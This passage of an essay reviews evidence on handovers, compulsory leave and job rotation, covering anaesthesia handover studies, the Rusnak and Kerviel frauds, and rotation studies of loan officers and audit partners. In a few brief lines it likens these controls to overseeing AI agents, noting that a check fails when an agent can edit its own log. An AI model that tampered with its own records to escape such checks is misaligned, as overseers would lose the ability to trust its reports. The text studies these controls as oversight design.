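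Other studies of hospital records have conflicting results. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (Saager, Hesler and colleagues, 2014) found that each handover was associated with 8% higher odds of death or a major complication, whether the person leaving was a senior anaesthetist, a trainee or a nurse. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (Sun and colleagues) covered 102,156 heart-surgery patients in Ontario and found more deaths after handovers, both at 30 days and at one year. But *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Terekhov, Ehrenfeld and colleagues, 2016) covered 140,754 anaesthetics in Tennessee and found no increase in adverse outcomes. The odds ratio for each additional handover was 0.957 (95% confidence interval 0.895 to 1.022), where 1 would mean no difference.

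Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) pooled 14 studies in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* and concluded that a handover raises the risk of death or serious complications by 44%. That figure is hard to reconcile with their table. Eight studies went into it, and after correction for other differences, the estimate was well below 44% in all but the smallest, which had only 927 patients. Three of the eight estimates showed a lower risk with a handover. An average cannot be that far above nearly all the estimates in it, so the individual studies are a better guide than the pooled number.

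### Why the trial and the Ontario study disagree

Melanie Meersch-Dini of University Hospital Münster led HandiCAP, a randomised trial of handovers. According to a congress report from ESAIC, the European society of anaesthetists, researchers at 12 German centres assigned 1,817 patients to either a complete handover or none between June 2019 and June 2021. All the patients already had serious illnesses and were about to have major surgery expected to last at least two hours. In the final analysis of 1,772 patients, 30% of those with a handover died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those without.

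The difference slightly favours handovers but could easily be chance. The trial's confidence interval, as listed by Zou and colleagues, corresponds to a range from about seven percentage points fewer bad outcomes with handovers to about two points more. The Ontario estimate of 6.8 points more is well outside that range, so sampling error in the trial does not explain the disagreement.

One likely explanation is that trouble during surgery causes handovers. If a patient bleeds unexpectedly, the operation may run past the end of the anaesthetist's shift, so somebody else takes over. If the patient then does badly because of the bleeding, the records show a bad outcome after a handover. The Ontario researchers corrected for the length of the operation, but a five-hour operation that was planned to last five hours can be very different from one that should have taken three. They also did not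 know when each handover took place. HandiCAP assigned handovers at random, so trouble during surgery could not influence which patients had one.

O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, studied 12,111 operations at two American hospitals. In a simple comparison, patients whose senior anaesthetist changed during surgery did worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' health, the length and complexity of the operation, and whether it began in the evening or at a weekend.

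The trial also tested a less disruptive kind of handover than many in Ontario. A Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of Meersch-Dini's talk explains that in Germany, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating theatres while a colleague stays in each room. When the colleague changed, the supervisor could still know the patient. In Canada, a physician typically looks after one patient directly, so a complete handover may leave nobody from the original anaesthetic team. The trial excluded night and weekend operations, when tired people hand over to colleagues who are covering more work.

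The trial's handovers may also have been better than usual. None of the hospitals had a standard protocol, but Meersch-Dini says the researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on and let them decide how. Knowing what to mention might have prevented some of the omissions that do harm elsewhere.

On balance, the trial is better evidence about whether a daytime handover harms patients, and the Ontario figure probably exaggerates the danger. Neither study shows whether the incoming anaesthetists caught any errors. If they caught some but the handovers also lost information, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average outcome unchanged. To find out, someone would have to sit in the operating theatre and record which errors were caught and what information was lost.

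In 2019, Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist, a hospital in North Carolina, tried to reduce the information lost in handovers during surgery. It began encouraging staff to use a structured form in the electronic record, with the patient's medicines, estimated blood loss, events so far, the anaesthetist's concerns and the plan for afterwards. *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) describes more than 120,000 operations at the hospital between 2016 and 2021, 40% of which included a handover. Patients with a handover did worse over the whole period. The hospital credits the change with making handovers safer. This fits the idea that missing information causes much of the harm, but the comparison is again before-and-after, and the later period includes the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed both the patients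 and the working conditions.

### Short breaks and permanent handovers

An anaesthetist who takes a break also hands over the patient, but then returns. Terekhov and colleagues counted these breaks separately from permanent handovers. According to Zou and colleagues' table, breaks were associated with 6.7% lower odds of death or serious complications, a statistically significant difference (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.890 to 0.977). In a smaller group of patients with detailed 30-day records, the odds were about 14% lower. Neither analysis found a significant difference for permanent handovers.

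Breaks might help more because a second person checks the patient without the first person's knowledge being permanently lost. A colleague who covers for twenty minutes looks at the patient, the monitors and the drugs with fresh eyes, and may ask about something odd. The original anaesthetist then returns, still knowing that the patient's blood pressure dropped after the first dose of a drug or that the surgeon expects a difficult half-hour. Each also briefs the other, so the returning anaesthetist hears someone else's account of the case.

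But the same result could come from rest alone or from how people choose when to take breaks. An anaesthetist is unlikely to leave while the patient is bleeding heavily, so patients whose anaesthetist took a break may already have been doing well. The correction for other differences can remove only part of this bias. The study covers a single American hospital, and HandiCAP did not test breaks. A trial that assigned breaks at random and counted the errors the covering colleague noticed could settle the question at fairly low cost.

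Other studies define handovers differently enough to make their results harder to compare. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist counted any replacement of an anaesthetist that lasted more than 35 minutes as a handover, so its figures would include cover for a long meal break.

### Longer shifts with fewer handovers

Three large American trials changed the number of handovers indirectly, by changing how long trainee doctors could work. Two of them were FIRST, which covered 117 surgical training programmes, and iCOMPARE, which covered 63 in internal medicine. Each programme either kept the usual limits on shift length or let trainees stay longer when they thought it useful. Both groups had the same cap, an average of 80 hours a week. Longer shifts let trainees see a patient through a crisis without handing over in the middle. Patients did about as well under either arrangement, judged by deaths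 and serious complications in FIRST and by deaths within 30 days in iCOMPARE.

ROSTERS compared doctors' shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16 hours in six children's intensive-care units. Doctors on the shorter shifts made more serious errors, although the researchers had expected fewer. These doctors also looked after more patients each, because the hospitals had to spread the same staff over more shifts. The difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor.

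All three trials changed fatigue and handovers at the same time, so none of them isolates the effect of a handover. If shorter shifts prevent some errors through rest and cause others through lost information, one would expect a result close to zero. An AI agent does not tire in this sense, so it would not gain the benefit of rest, and the hospital trials provide little evidence about whether interrupting an agent is worthwhile.

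### Handover sheets go out of date

Doctors usually carry a printed sheet listing their patients' medicines, diets and plans, and consult it when a nurse calls. The sheet starts to go out of date as soon as it is printed. Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues (2016) measured how quickly this happens in *Half-life of a printed handoff document*. They reviewed all 1,563 orders that staff wrote for 100 adult patients at a San Francisco teaching hospital during one 24-hour period in 2014. They counted an order if it changed a patient's medicines, diet, location or code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation).

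The half-life of a handover sheet is the time until half the patients on it have at least one outdated entry. It was 6 hours on the night shift and 3.3 hours on the day shift. A doctor who receives a sheet with 20 patients at six in the evening can expect 10 of them to have an outdated entry by midnight, and about two more by morning. Unlike radioactive decay, the rate slowed overnight, because staff wrote fewer new orders in the second half of the night. After twelve hours, 59% of patients had an outdated entry, compared with the 75% that a constant rate would have produced.

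Ninety per cent of the changes concerned medicines, and many were probably harmless. Rosenbluth and colleagues did not look for injuries, and they reconstructed what a sheet would have contained instead of collecting real ones. But some changes matter a great deal. Changes to code status were more common at night, when a doctor who does not know the patient may have to decide within seconds whether to start resuscitation. The researchers also describe a senior doctor who hears that a patient has a new fever but does not know that a junior colleague has stopped the antibiotics.

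Staff can avoid relying on an outdated handover sheet for medicines and diet by reading the live electronic record, where every order appears as soon as somebody writes it. The sheet is more useful for things that change slowly or that the record does not contain, such as why the day doctor chose one treatment over another. Notes passed between runs of an AI agent can also go out of date if other people or programs are changing the same files.

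Doctors also divide their time unevenly during a handover. Researchers who recorded intensive-care doctors handing over found that patients near the start of the list got more discussion than those near the end, and how ill the patients were did not fully explain the difference. At 2.5 minutes each, 20 patients take 50 minutes, and doctors finishing a shift are tired and want to go home. I-PASS puts illness severity first, which lets doctors begin with the sickest patients instead of following bed order. That would not have helped the girl with diabetes, because the day doctor had labelled her stable. With a long list, he would have reached her late, and the night doctor might have had no time to repeat the case back.

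## How compulsory leave exposes fraud

Hospital handovers depend on the outgoing doctor wanting the next one to know the truth, but an employee who is stealing may brief a colleague carefully about everything except the theft. Banks therefore use compulsory leave, a rule that an employee must be absent for an unbroken period while someone else does the job. It works much better against frauds that need regular upkeep than against others, and banks often fail to enforce it. At Allfirst, an American bank, John Rusnak hid losses of $691 million and kept trading during his holidays. At Société Générale in Paris, Jérôme Kerviel took hardly any holidays, and his hidden trades cost the bank €4.9 billion.

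### A theft that needs regular attention

Suppose a clerk at a small bank records customers' monthly loan repayments, which are all $900. A customer called Adams pays in cash, and the clerk keeps the money. The bank's computer will send Adams a reminder if no payment appears on his account within twelve days. The next week Baker's cheque arrives, and the clerk credits it to Adams. Baker's account is now missing a payment, so the clerk covers it with Clark's, and later covers Clark's account with Davis's payment. Accountants call this lapping. The bank is always $900 short, but the shortage never stays on one account long enough to trigger a reminder.

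A clerk hiding a single theft has to move the shortage at least every twelve days. If he steals three more times, he has four shortages with separate deadlines and has to move one about every three days.

He can still take a week off if he prepares for it. On his last Friday, he uses four new payments to cover the four short accounts, which gives each shortage twelve more days before a reminder goes out. He returns on the Monday, ten days later, and carries on. If he has to stay away for two weeks, the reminders go out on the second Wednesday. A customer, Evans, phones to say she has paid, and the colleague filling in finds that her cheque reached the bank but was credited to Davis's account. Davis's payment was credited to Clark, Clark's to Baker and Baker's to Adams, whose cash never reached the bank.

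Compulsory leave exposes a fraud only if it lasts longer than the fraud can go without attention, and that time varies from one fraud to another. A sudden absence, such as an illness, can expose the fraud sooner because the clerk committing it has no chance to prepare.

The clerk also needs to be present to answer questions. If Evans had phoned while he was at work, he could have apologised for a posting error and corrected her account with the next payment. *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a letter to a banker from California's bank regulator, the Department of Business Oversight, gives both reasons for compulsory leave. The regulator wrote that anyone embezzling a substantial sum usually has to be there constantly to manipulate records and respond to customers.

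Compulsory leave can miss frauds that need no upkeep. If a purchasing manager takes a bribe to accept a supplier's high prices, the contract is genuine and the invoices match it, so a colleague who fills in for a month will pay them. Someone who steals once and hides it with a single false entry may also escape detection if nobody has a reason to look at that entry again.

### What the leave has to include

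Four conditions have to hold for the clerk's absence to expose him. First, he must be away continuously for longer than the fraud can stay hidden without him. Ten single days off spread over the year would never leave a shortage unattended for that long.

The bank must also cut off his access, including any access from home. BankersOnline, a trade website, advises banks to collect an employee's metal and electronic keys, and to remind the employee that they may use the bank only as a customer until the leave ends. Indirect access matters too, because the clerk can keep the theft going while on leave if he can phone a colleague and ask her to "move that payment to Evans, I posted it wrongly".

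For the leave to expose the fraud, someone else has to do his regular work while he is away. A colleague who handles only emergencies and leaves the rest until he returns won't open Evans's letter of complaint.

Finally, that colleague needs records the clerk could not have altered. In the example, the colleague had the bank's copy of the cheque and a customer who knew what she had paid. If the colleague had only had a spreadsheet the clerk maintained, she would have seen what he wanted her to see. The same problem arises when an AI agent can edit its own log.

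BankersOnline adds that such controls protect innocent employees from suspicion. When money goes missing, an employee has some evidence in their favour if a colleague recently took over their work for two weeks.

### The two-week rule in American banking

The most detailed official version is *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37), which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued in 1996 after illegal activity caused several large trading losses. It asks banks to identify employees in sensitive positions, particularly in trading and wire transfers, and to keep them away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. During that time the bank must deny them remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions and have another employee process their daily work. Banks may move people between jobs instead, which can suit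 a small bank that would struggle to cover a long absence. Managers may grant exceptions but must document them and tell the internal auditors.

The Federal Reserve reasons that the absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor them. Two weeks is therefore a minimum, and a bank whose trades take a month to settle would need more. The Federal Reserve offers no data showing that two weeks is the right length. The date can matter as much as the length. A text quoted in BankersOnline's *Two Weeks Vacation Rules* (2003), a discussion among bankers, recommends that leave include the end of a month, when banks prepare key internal reports.

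The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, set out its policy in a 1995 letter, FIL-52-95. One banker in that discussion had heard that the FDIC had cut its requirement from the traditional two weeks to one, but he could find nothing newer than the 1995 letter, which gave two weeks.

Both policies appear to remain in force. The Federal Reserve revised its guidance on 1 October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk. The FDIC's list of expired and withdrawn letters, *Inactive Financial Institution Letters*, does not include FIL-52-95. These documents are guidance to banks about sound practice, and the California regulator acknowledged in 1985 that no state law explicitly required two weeks' leave.

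### Rusnak traded on holiday

Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, belonged to Allied Irish Banks (AIB). When the fraud was discovered in February 2002, AIB's directors commissioned an investigation, which produced Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). The investigators had 30 days, and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

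Rusnak, a currency trader, lost heavily around 1997 on a bet that the yen would rise, and he hid the loss by recording fake options. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and the buyer pays a premium for it. He recorded selling one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and buying another from the same bank for the same premium, so no cash had to move. The option he sold expired that day and dropped off the books, while the one he bought lasted about a month and remained as an apparent asset that offset his losses. When it came due, he replaced it with a new one.

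The bank also capped his value at risk, an estimate of how much his positions might lose in bad conditions. Risk-control staff calculated it with a spreadsheet that took information from Rusnak's own computer, so he kept it down by supplying false trades supposedly made late in the day. AIB's specialists sampled 58 days from one three-month period and found such entries on 52 of them.

Rusnak did take holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was away, so no colleague had to take over his positions. The investigators believed that the bank's failure to cut off his access had ruined the effect of the two-week rule.

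The bank's records were also open to tampering. For a time, the exchange rates used to value his trades passed through his computer before reaching the back office, the department that processes and confirms trades. In 2001 risk staff found that the spreadsheet cells for the yen and the euro did not take their rates directly from Reuters, the market data service. A colleague covering for him might have valued his positions at prices he had invented.

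If the bank had cut off Rusnak's access, two weeks might have been too short to expose the false options, because he could have renewed them all just before he left. The late-day trades would probably have exposed him sooner, because he needed to enter them almost daily, and without them his reported risk could have jumped well above his limit. Someone would then have had to look into the jump without Rusnak there to explain it.

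Allfirst finally caught Rusnak by checking trades with the other banks involved. In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. Rusnak had apparently persuaded the employee that paired options needed no confirmation because they cancelled out, which also spared the employee from phoning Asia in the middle of the night. The supervisor told the employee to confirm such trades in future. At the end of January he found that the employee still wasn't doing so, and ordered the calls that same night. The Asian banks either had no record of the options or did not trade such options. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations, which he had forged on his computer and stored in a file labelled "fake docs", and the following Monday he did not come to work.

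The investigators, Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, called the failure to confirm trades the most critical lapse, so leave would have been a backup check. Even so, if proper leave had exposed the fraud in 1999, the bank would have lost only about 13% of the final amount. The hidden loss grew from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001. The investigators recommended strictly enforcing the two-week rule, with no remote access and very little telephone contact with the office.

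### Kerviel put off his leave

Kerviel's job included hedging products that Société Générale sold to investors, which should have left him with little exposure to the market. Instead he made enormous bets on share indexes and hid them with fictitious trades in the opposite direction. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's own inspectors reported 947 fictitious trades that concealed the size or unrealised profits of his positions, and another 115 fictitious transactions, mostly matched purchases and sales, that concealed profits or losses he had already made.

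Many of the fictitious trades had start dates weeks ahead. By normal market practice, the bank would ask the other party to confirm such a trade only a few days before it started. Kerviel cancelled each one before then and replaced it with another. From July 2005, when the first fictitious trades appeared, to January 2008, he entered an average of about three every two working days, though the pace probably varied a great deal. He also had to adjust them as his real positions changed. The inspectors thought this must have added a major workload to his legitimate job.

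The superior of Kerviel's manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times: in his 2006 and 2007 appraisals and in February and November 2007. Each time Kerviel gave an explanation, repeatedly mentioning his father's death, and nothing changed. According to Naked Capitalism's *The Real Failure of Controls at Societe Generale* (2008), the bank said he took only four days off in August 2007 and postponed a holiday at the end of the year. The bank failed to make him take an unbroken absence, so the other three conditions never became relevant.

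In January 2008, Kerviel's concealment depended heavily on his being at work. Early that month he had a colleague change the other party on eight fictitious trades from a subsidiary of the bank to an outside firm. On 7 January the risk department's figures showed an enormous exposure to that firm. The next day, an employee asked Kerviel to explain, and later admitted that he had not understood the reply. On 9 January another employee pressed him twice. That evening Kerviel cancelled the trades, the alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed. If he had been on leave with no access, a colleague would have had to explain trades that nobody else knew about.

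The eight trades were still in a file that the back office had sent to the accounts department on the morning of 8 January, before he cancelled them. On 15 January the accountants used the file to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold, and got an absurdly high figure, which they traced to those trades. The fraud came to light within days. The decisive evidence was this file, which he could not alter and which would have exposed him even if he had never missed a day of work.

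It is less certain that two weeks' leave in 2007 would have caught him. Besides the fictitious trades, he used false accounting adjustments to reduce his apparent profits, and the bank checked these adjustments only at the end of the month. He entered one on 13 August and cancelled it on 31 August, and he could have been away for most of that time without touching it. Leave that included the end of the month would have been a better test. His fictitious trades could also stay in place for weeks, although any change in his real positions would have needed a matching change in the false ones.

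The bank suspected that he had help as well. His trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but the inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and they left the courts to decide whether the two had colluded. An assistant who enters trades on request could keep a fraud going while the trader is on leave, even without knowing about it, so the Federal Reserve tells banks not to let colleagues carry out an absent employee's instructions.

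Refusing leave is easier to treat as a warning sign after a fraud than before one. Société Générale's inspectors ranked it below other signs, such as unexplained profits and cash flows. They later screened the bank's other trading staff for several signs, including low absence, and examined 315 people, none of whom had used Kerviel's methods. Most people who skip holidays are probably busy or ambitious, and with compulsory leave managers don't have to decide whom to suspect.

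### What the 2026 fraud figures show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which employees, managers or owners defrauded their own organisations. Half the frauds cost at least $104,000, and a typical one lasted twelve months before anyone detected it.

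In 27% of the cases, the organisation had job rotation or compulsory leave. The median loss in those cases was $65,000, compared with $128,000 in the others, and the median duration of the fraud was 8 months, compared with 12. In organisations that used surprise audits, the median duration was 8 months, compared with 16 in those that did not.

ACFE describes the relationship between controls and losses only as an association, and its sample consists of frauds that somebody detected, so its figures don't show that compulsory leave halves losses. Two companies could each suffer ten thefts of $20,000 and one of $200,000. If the first has compulsory leave and discovers all eleven, its median loss is $20,000. If the second notices only the large theft, its median is $200,000, although both companies lost the same amount. Leave may also bias the comparison in the other direction by uncovering old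 and expensive frauds that would otherwise never have entered the sample.

ACFE also puts compulsory leave and job rotation in one category, although employees return to their jobs after leave and may not after rotation. Either control could account for most of the difference.

Organisations with these controls also differ from the others. About 32% of larger organisations have job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 8% of small ones. Size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost half, because the median losses for the four size groups range only from $100,000 to $126,000, with small businesses the highest. The other precautions that tend to accompany these controls are a more likely explanation. An organisation that can spare a trained replacement for two weeks probably also has auditors, separates duties and gives staff a way to report suspicions. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds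 in the study, and a good reporting system could shorten a fraud without anyone going on leave.

A simple calculation suggests that the controls miss many frauds. Suppose every employee takes compulsory leave once a year, frauds begin at random times and leave exposes all of them. Then no fraud would last much more than a year, and half would last less than six months, but ACFE's median is eight months. Some organisations in the group may have had only job rotation, perhaps every few years, and others may have enforced their leave policy as loosely as Allfirst did. Some frauds also need no upkeep. Corruption, such as taking a bribe from a supplier, featured in 45% of ACFE's cases, and leave is poorly suited to finding it.

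The median was eight months both in organisations with surprise audits and in those with rotation or leave. The difference is larger for surprise audits, at eight months instead of four, only because organisations without them had a higher median than organisations without rotation or leave. Many organisations presumably have both controls, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

Auditors can also miss a fraud by sampling the wrong transactions. In August 2000 Allfirst's auditors checked whether 25 treasury transactions had proper confirmations. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. The investigators calculated that checking one more option would have given the auditors about a 75% chance of finding a false one, and checking four more, over 95%. During compulsory leave, the stand-in doesn't need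 to choose a sample, because the neglected fraud may produce an unexplained balance or an angry customer. But if the fraud can run unattended for longer than the leave, the stand-in may see nothing, while an auditor who happens to pick a false trade can find it at any time.

A large bank could measure the effect of compulsory leave more convincingly by introducing it at different branches in random order. It would need to compare branches with and without compulsory leave over the same period, then audit a random sample of accounts at every branch to estimate how many frauds each group had missed. It should also record who discovered each fraud and how, to distinguish thefts found by a stand-in from thefts that ended because the employee knew a stand-in was coming.

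## How job rotation changes what people report

A bank clerk who knows that a colleague will take over next month may decide not to steal. The combined fraud figures for rotation and leave don't measure how often this happens, because there is no case to investigate when nobody steals. Loan officers are easier to study because they give the bank a written opinion of each borrower every month. At a bank in Argentina, these opinions became more honest in the months before a planned change of officer, even when the change did not take place. At a bank in India, the loans that officers made shortly before a planned move turned out worse than their earlier ones. Both groups were reacting to a change they expected, and much of the difference between them seems to come from what a successor could check.

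### Why an officer would report her own bad loan

A loan officer often recommends how much to lend to a firm and later reports how likely the firm is to repay. If the firm gets into trouble, an honest report reflects badly on her lending, although it also shows that she was paying attention. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) modeled this conflict in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, assuming that the officer cares only about how able the bank thinks she is.

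Suppose a good loan officer's loans are sound 70% of the time and a poor officer's 30%. When a loan goes bad, a good officer notices in 65% of cases and a poor one in 35%. The bank assumes that officers report any trouble they notice, and it starts by giving one officer a 50% chance of being good. She then notices that one of her loans has gone bad. The chance that a loan goes bad and is reported is 19.5% for a good officer (0.30 × 0.65) and 24.5% for a poor one (0.70 × 0.35), so if she reports it, the bank lowers her chance of being good to 19.5/44, or 44%. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever looks, the bank raises it to 52% by the same kind of calculation, so she is better off not reporting the loan.

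Silence becomes riskier if a successor is about to take over. The successor has an even chance of noticing the bad loan and no reason to hide it, because someone else made it. If the successor reports it, the bank concludes that the first officer lent badly and also failed to notice, and its estimate of the chance that she is good drops to 19%. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to 59%. Staying silent therefore leaves her with 39% on average, less than the 44% she gets by admitting the loan is bad.

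Rotation does not always make reporting the better choice. If the 70% were 80% and the 65% were 60%, a bad loan would be much stronger evidence about her lending than a report would be about her alertness, and she would still do better to stay silent (40% against 27%). She also has a reason to wait, because the firm may recover before anyone else looks at it. The model therefore predicts that officers hide bad news in the middle of an assignment and report it near the end.

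### Ratings at a bank in Argentina

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini tested this using records on 100 officers and 1,248 firms from a multinational bank's small and medium business division in Argentina. Every month, officers rated each of their firms from 1 (safest) to 3, with 4 and 5 reserved for firms already in default. The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. Of the assignments that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months. The deadline depended on when the officer had taken over the firm, not on how the firm was doing.

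A rating can change because the firm has changed, so the researchers compared it with the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. Argentina's central bank published these, and the median firm borrowed from seven banks. If a firm's prospects worsened, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too. A change at this bank alone pointed to its officer. (The main analysis stops at the end of 2001, because the central bank then closed the register to the public for more than a year.)

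Among firms that an officer had handled for one year, those rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than those rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had vanished, so the distinction between a 1 and a 2 added no information to the competitors' ratings. By the end of the third year, with the deadline close, the difference was 28 points. The average rating worsened by only 12% of a standard deviation over that last year, but the downgrades fell on firms more likely to default later.

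The best evidence that anticipation caused this comes from the officers who stayed. About 42% of the assignments that reached 34 months continued past the deadline, and the ratings in them had improved beforehand just as they had in the others. No newcomer had arrived to influence these ratings. The improvement stopped once the deadline had passed, which is hard to explain if officers were just getting to know their firms better. A separate rating, which a computer calculated from accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern. This suggests that officers passed on more of what they already knew as the deadline approached, rather than gathering more facts.

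Between five and two quarters before the deadline, the bank's lending to these firms grew by 41% relative to other banks' lending. (The researchers read a difference of 0.41 in logarithms as 41%, but the exact conversion is about 51%.) They attribute the growth to the bank now being able to identify its sound borrowers and being willing to lend them more.

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on pay, so they measured careers by how many firms and how much lending the bank entrusted to each officer. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If her successor made the downgrade, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as great according to the paper's introduction, and four to five times as great according to its detailed results. Reporting bad news in the first six months did not harm the successor's career.

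Officers downgraded firms about ten times as often in the six months before the deadline as in the six months after it. A manager who judged rotation by what successors found would therefore have seen almost none of its effect. Any count of the errors found by a nurse at a handover or a stand-in during compulsory leave has the same problem, because it leaves out whatever people corrected beforehand.

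The improvement was temporary, however, and the ratings were least useful in the second year of an assignment, when the deadline was still far off. The study also covers only one bank, where everyone worked under the rule, so it does not show what the officers would have reported without it.

### Crop loans in India

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, accept the Argentine result but argue that it depends on hard information, such as a firm's accounts or a missed payment, which one person can hide but another can verify. Soft information rests on judgement, and a second person cannot readily check it. Two farmers may both have repaid every past loan, but one has relatives who would help after a bad harvest, while the other plans to spend the money on a family ceremony. A loan officer learns this by knowing the village, but the file looks the same whether or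 not she makes the effort.

Soft information makes it hard to assign blame when one loan officer takes over from another. Suppose an officer makes a farmer a twelve-month loan six months before she leaves, and he does not repay. She may have chosen him carelessly, or her successor may have failed to keep in touch with him. The bank can't tell which, so neither officer can expect much credit for working hard or much blame for not doing so.

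The researchers studied 43,771 crop loans that 14 rural branches of an Indian public-sector bank made between October 2005 and May 2012. The median loan was 30,000 rupees, or about $450. The farmers had no audited accounts and filed no tax returns. They had to repay the whole sum after exactly a year, so the bank got no early warning from missed instalments. Most borrowers (63%) defaulted by missing the due date, although many paid later. The branch manager approved every loan after meeting the borrower. The bank moved managers after about three years, so a manager could work out which loans would fall due under a successor.

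Loans made from a manager's 27th month onwards did progressively worse. Loans made in the last six months of the expected three years were 10 percentage points more likely to default than earlier ones. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month.

The successor might have caused this, since a new manager does not know the farmers and may refuse to keep covering up old bad loans with new ones. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at managers whose transfers came late, so that they were still there to collect some loans they had expected to leave behind. Those loans were 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to default than the same managers' earlier ones, depending on the statistical controls. As in Argentina, expecting to leave was enough to change how people worked, but here it made the work worse.

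Loans that did pass to a new manager were 42 to 48 percentage points more likely to default than the rest. That figure is higher than for managers who stayed, so the successors may have added to the defaults because they made less effort or knew less. Bhowal and colleagues describe their evidence for this as only suggestive.

### How both findings can be true

The Indian managers behaved much like the Argentine officers where a record existed. The bank's files showed whether a farmer had defaulted on an earlier loan, which a successor could check. As their transfers approached, managers became less likely to lend to farmers with a default on file. They seem to have taken more care over the one thing a successor could check and less care over everything else. The two studies are compatible if expecting a successor improves work that leaves a record the successor can check, and weakens work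 that leaves no such record and shows results only after the transfer.

Rotation also brought out soft information, so the division between hard and soft information is less clear than it sounds above. The Argentine ratings that improved were the ones that included the officer's own judgement, while the computer's rating, which used only verifiable facts, stayed the same. The model requires bad news to be verifiable once somebody reports it, and a failing firm's missed payments would soon confirm it.

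The studies also measured different behaviour: honesty about existing loans in Argentina and care over new ones in India. The rotation rules differed too. In Argentina each firm had its own three-year deadline, so an officer was always near the end with some borrowers and at the beginning with others. An Indian manager left the whole branch at once, so for most of her final year someone else would have to deal with the consequences of nearly every loan she made. Staggered deadlines might have prevented some of the damage, though neither study tests this.

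### A laboratory test with bribes

Rotation can reduce corruption even if the successor never checks the predecessor's work. Neither party to a bribe can sue the other for breaking the agreement, so they have to rely on trust. Dealing with the same person repeatedly builds that trust, which rotation interrupts. In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive posts. Abbink (1999) tested the idea in *Staff Rotation* with students at the University of Bonn.

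In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, to a player acting as an official. Making an offer cost the firm two talers, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers, and one that paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three from each of the 16 other people in the room. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their winnings and drop out. The instructions did not mention bribery.

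If the firm paid the official six talers and the official favoured it in return, both finished the round with 48, more than the 36 they got by acting honestly. But an official who took the six talers and then chose honestly got 54. With the same partner every round, an official who cheated the firm this way could expect no more bribes, but with a new partner every round, the official had much less to lose.

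In an earlier experiment with the same rules and fixed pairs, firms offered 2.93 talers on average, and officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds. When Abbink changed the pairs at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and harmful choices fell to 14.3%. No real office could give a firm a new official for every application, and the game leaves out the cost of training people for new posts, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size.

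Later experiments found broadly similar results, but they differ on whose behaviour changes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers, and that the German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes.

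### Changing the audit partner

A long relationship can also be useful. An accounting firm partner who has led a listed company's audits for years may become too friendly with its managers, but also knows where to look for problems. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner must give up the client after five years and stay away for another five. Supporters of the rule expect the new partner, who did not approve last year's procedures, to take a "fresh look" at them.

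Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator on more than 3,300 clients of six large accounting firms between 2008 and 2014. Audits should have improved as the five-year limit approached if partners behaved like the Argentine loan officers, and just after a new partner took over if fresh looks mattered. The researchers found little sign of either in most of their measures, which included errors that companies later had to correct and audit faults found by the regulator's inspectors. However, companies announced corrections to past accounts more often during a new partner's first two years, perhaps because the new partners had found old mistakes.

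New partners needed time to learn about the client. Audit hours rose in the first year, although the firms charged less. For large clients, firms seem to have let the next partner "shadow" the outgoing one during the final year. Shadowing passes on knowledge, but the successor may also pick up the outgoing partner's assumptions, just as an adviser who has sat with a control-room crew since the start of the shift may pick up the crew's.

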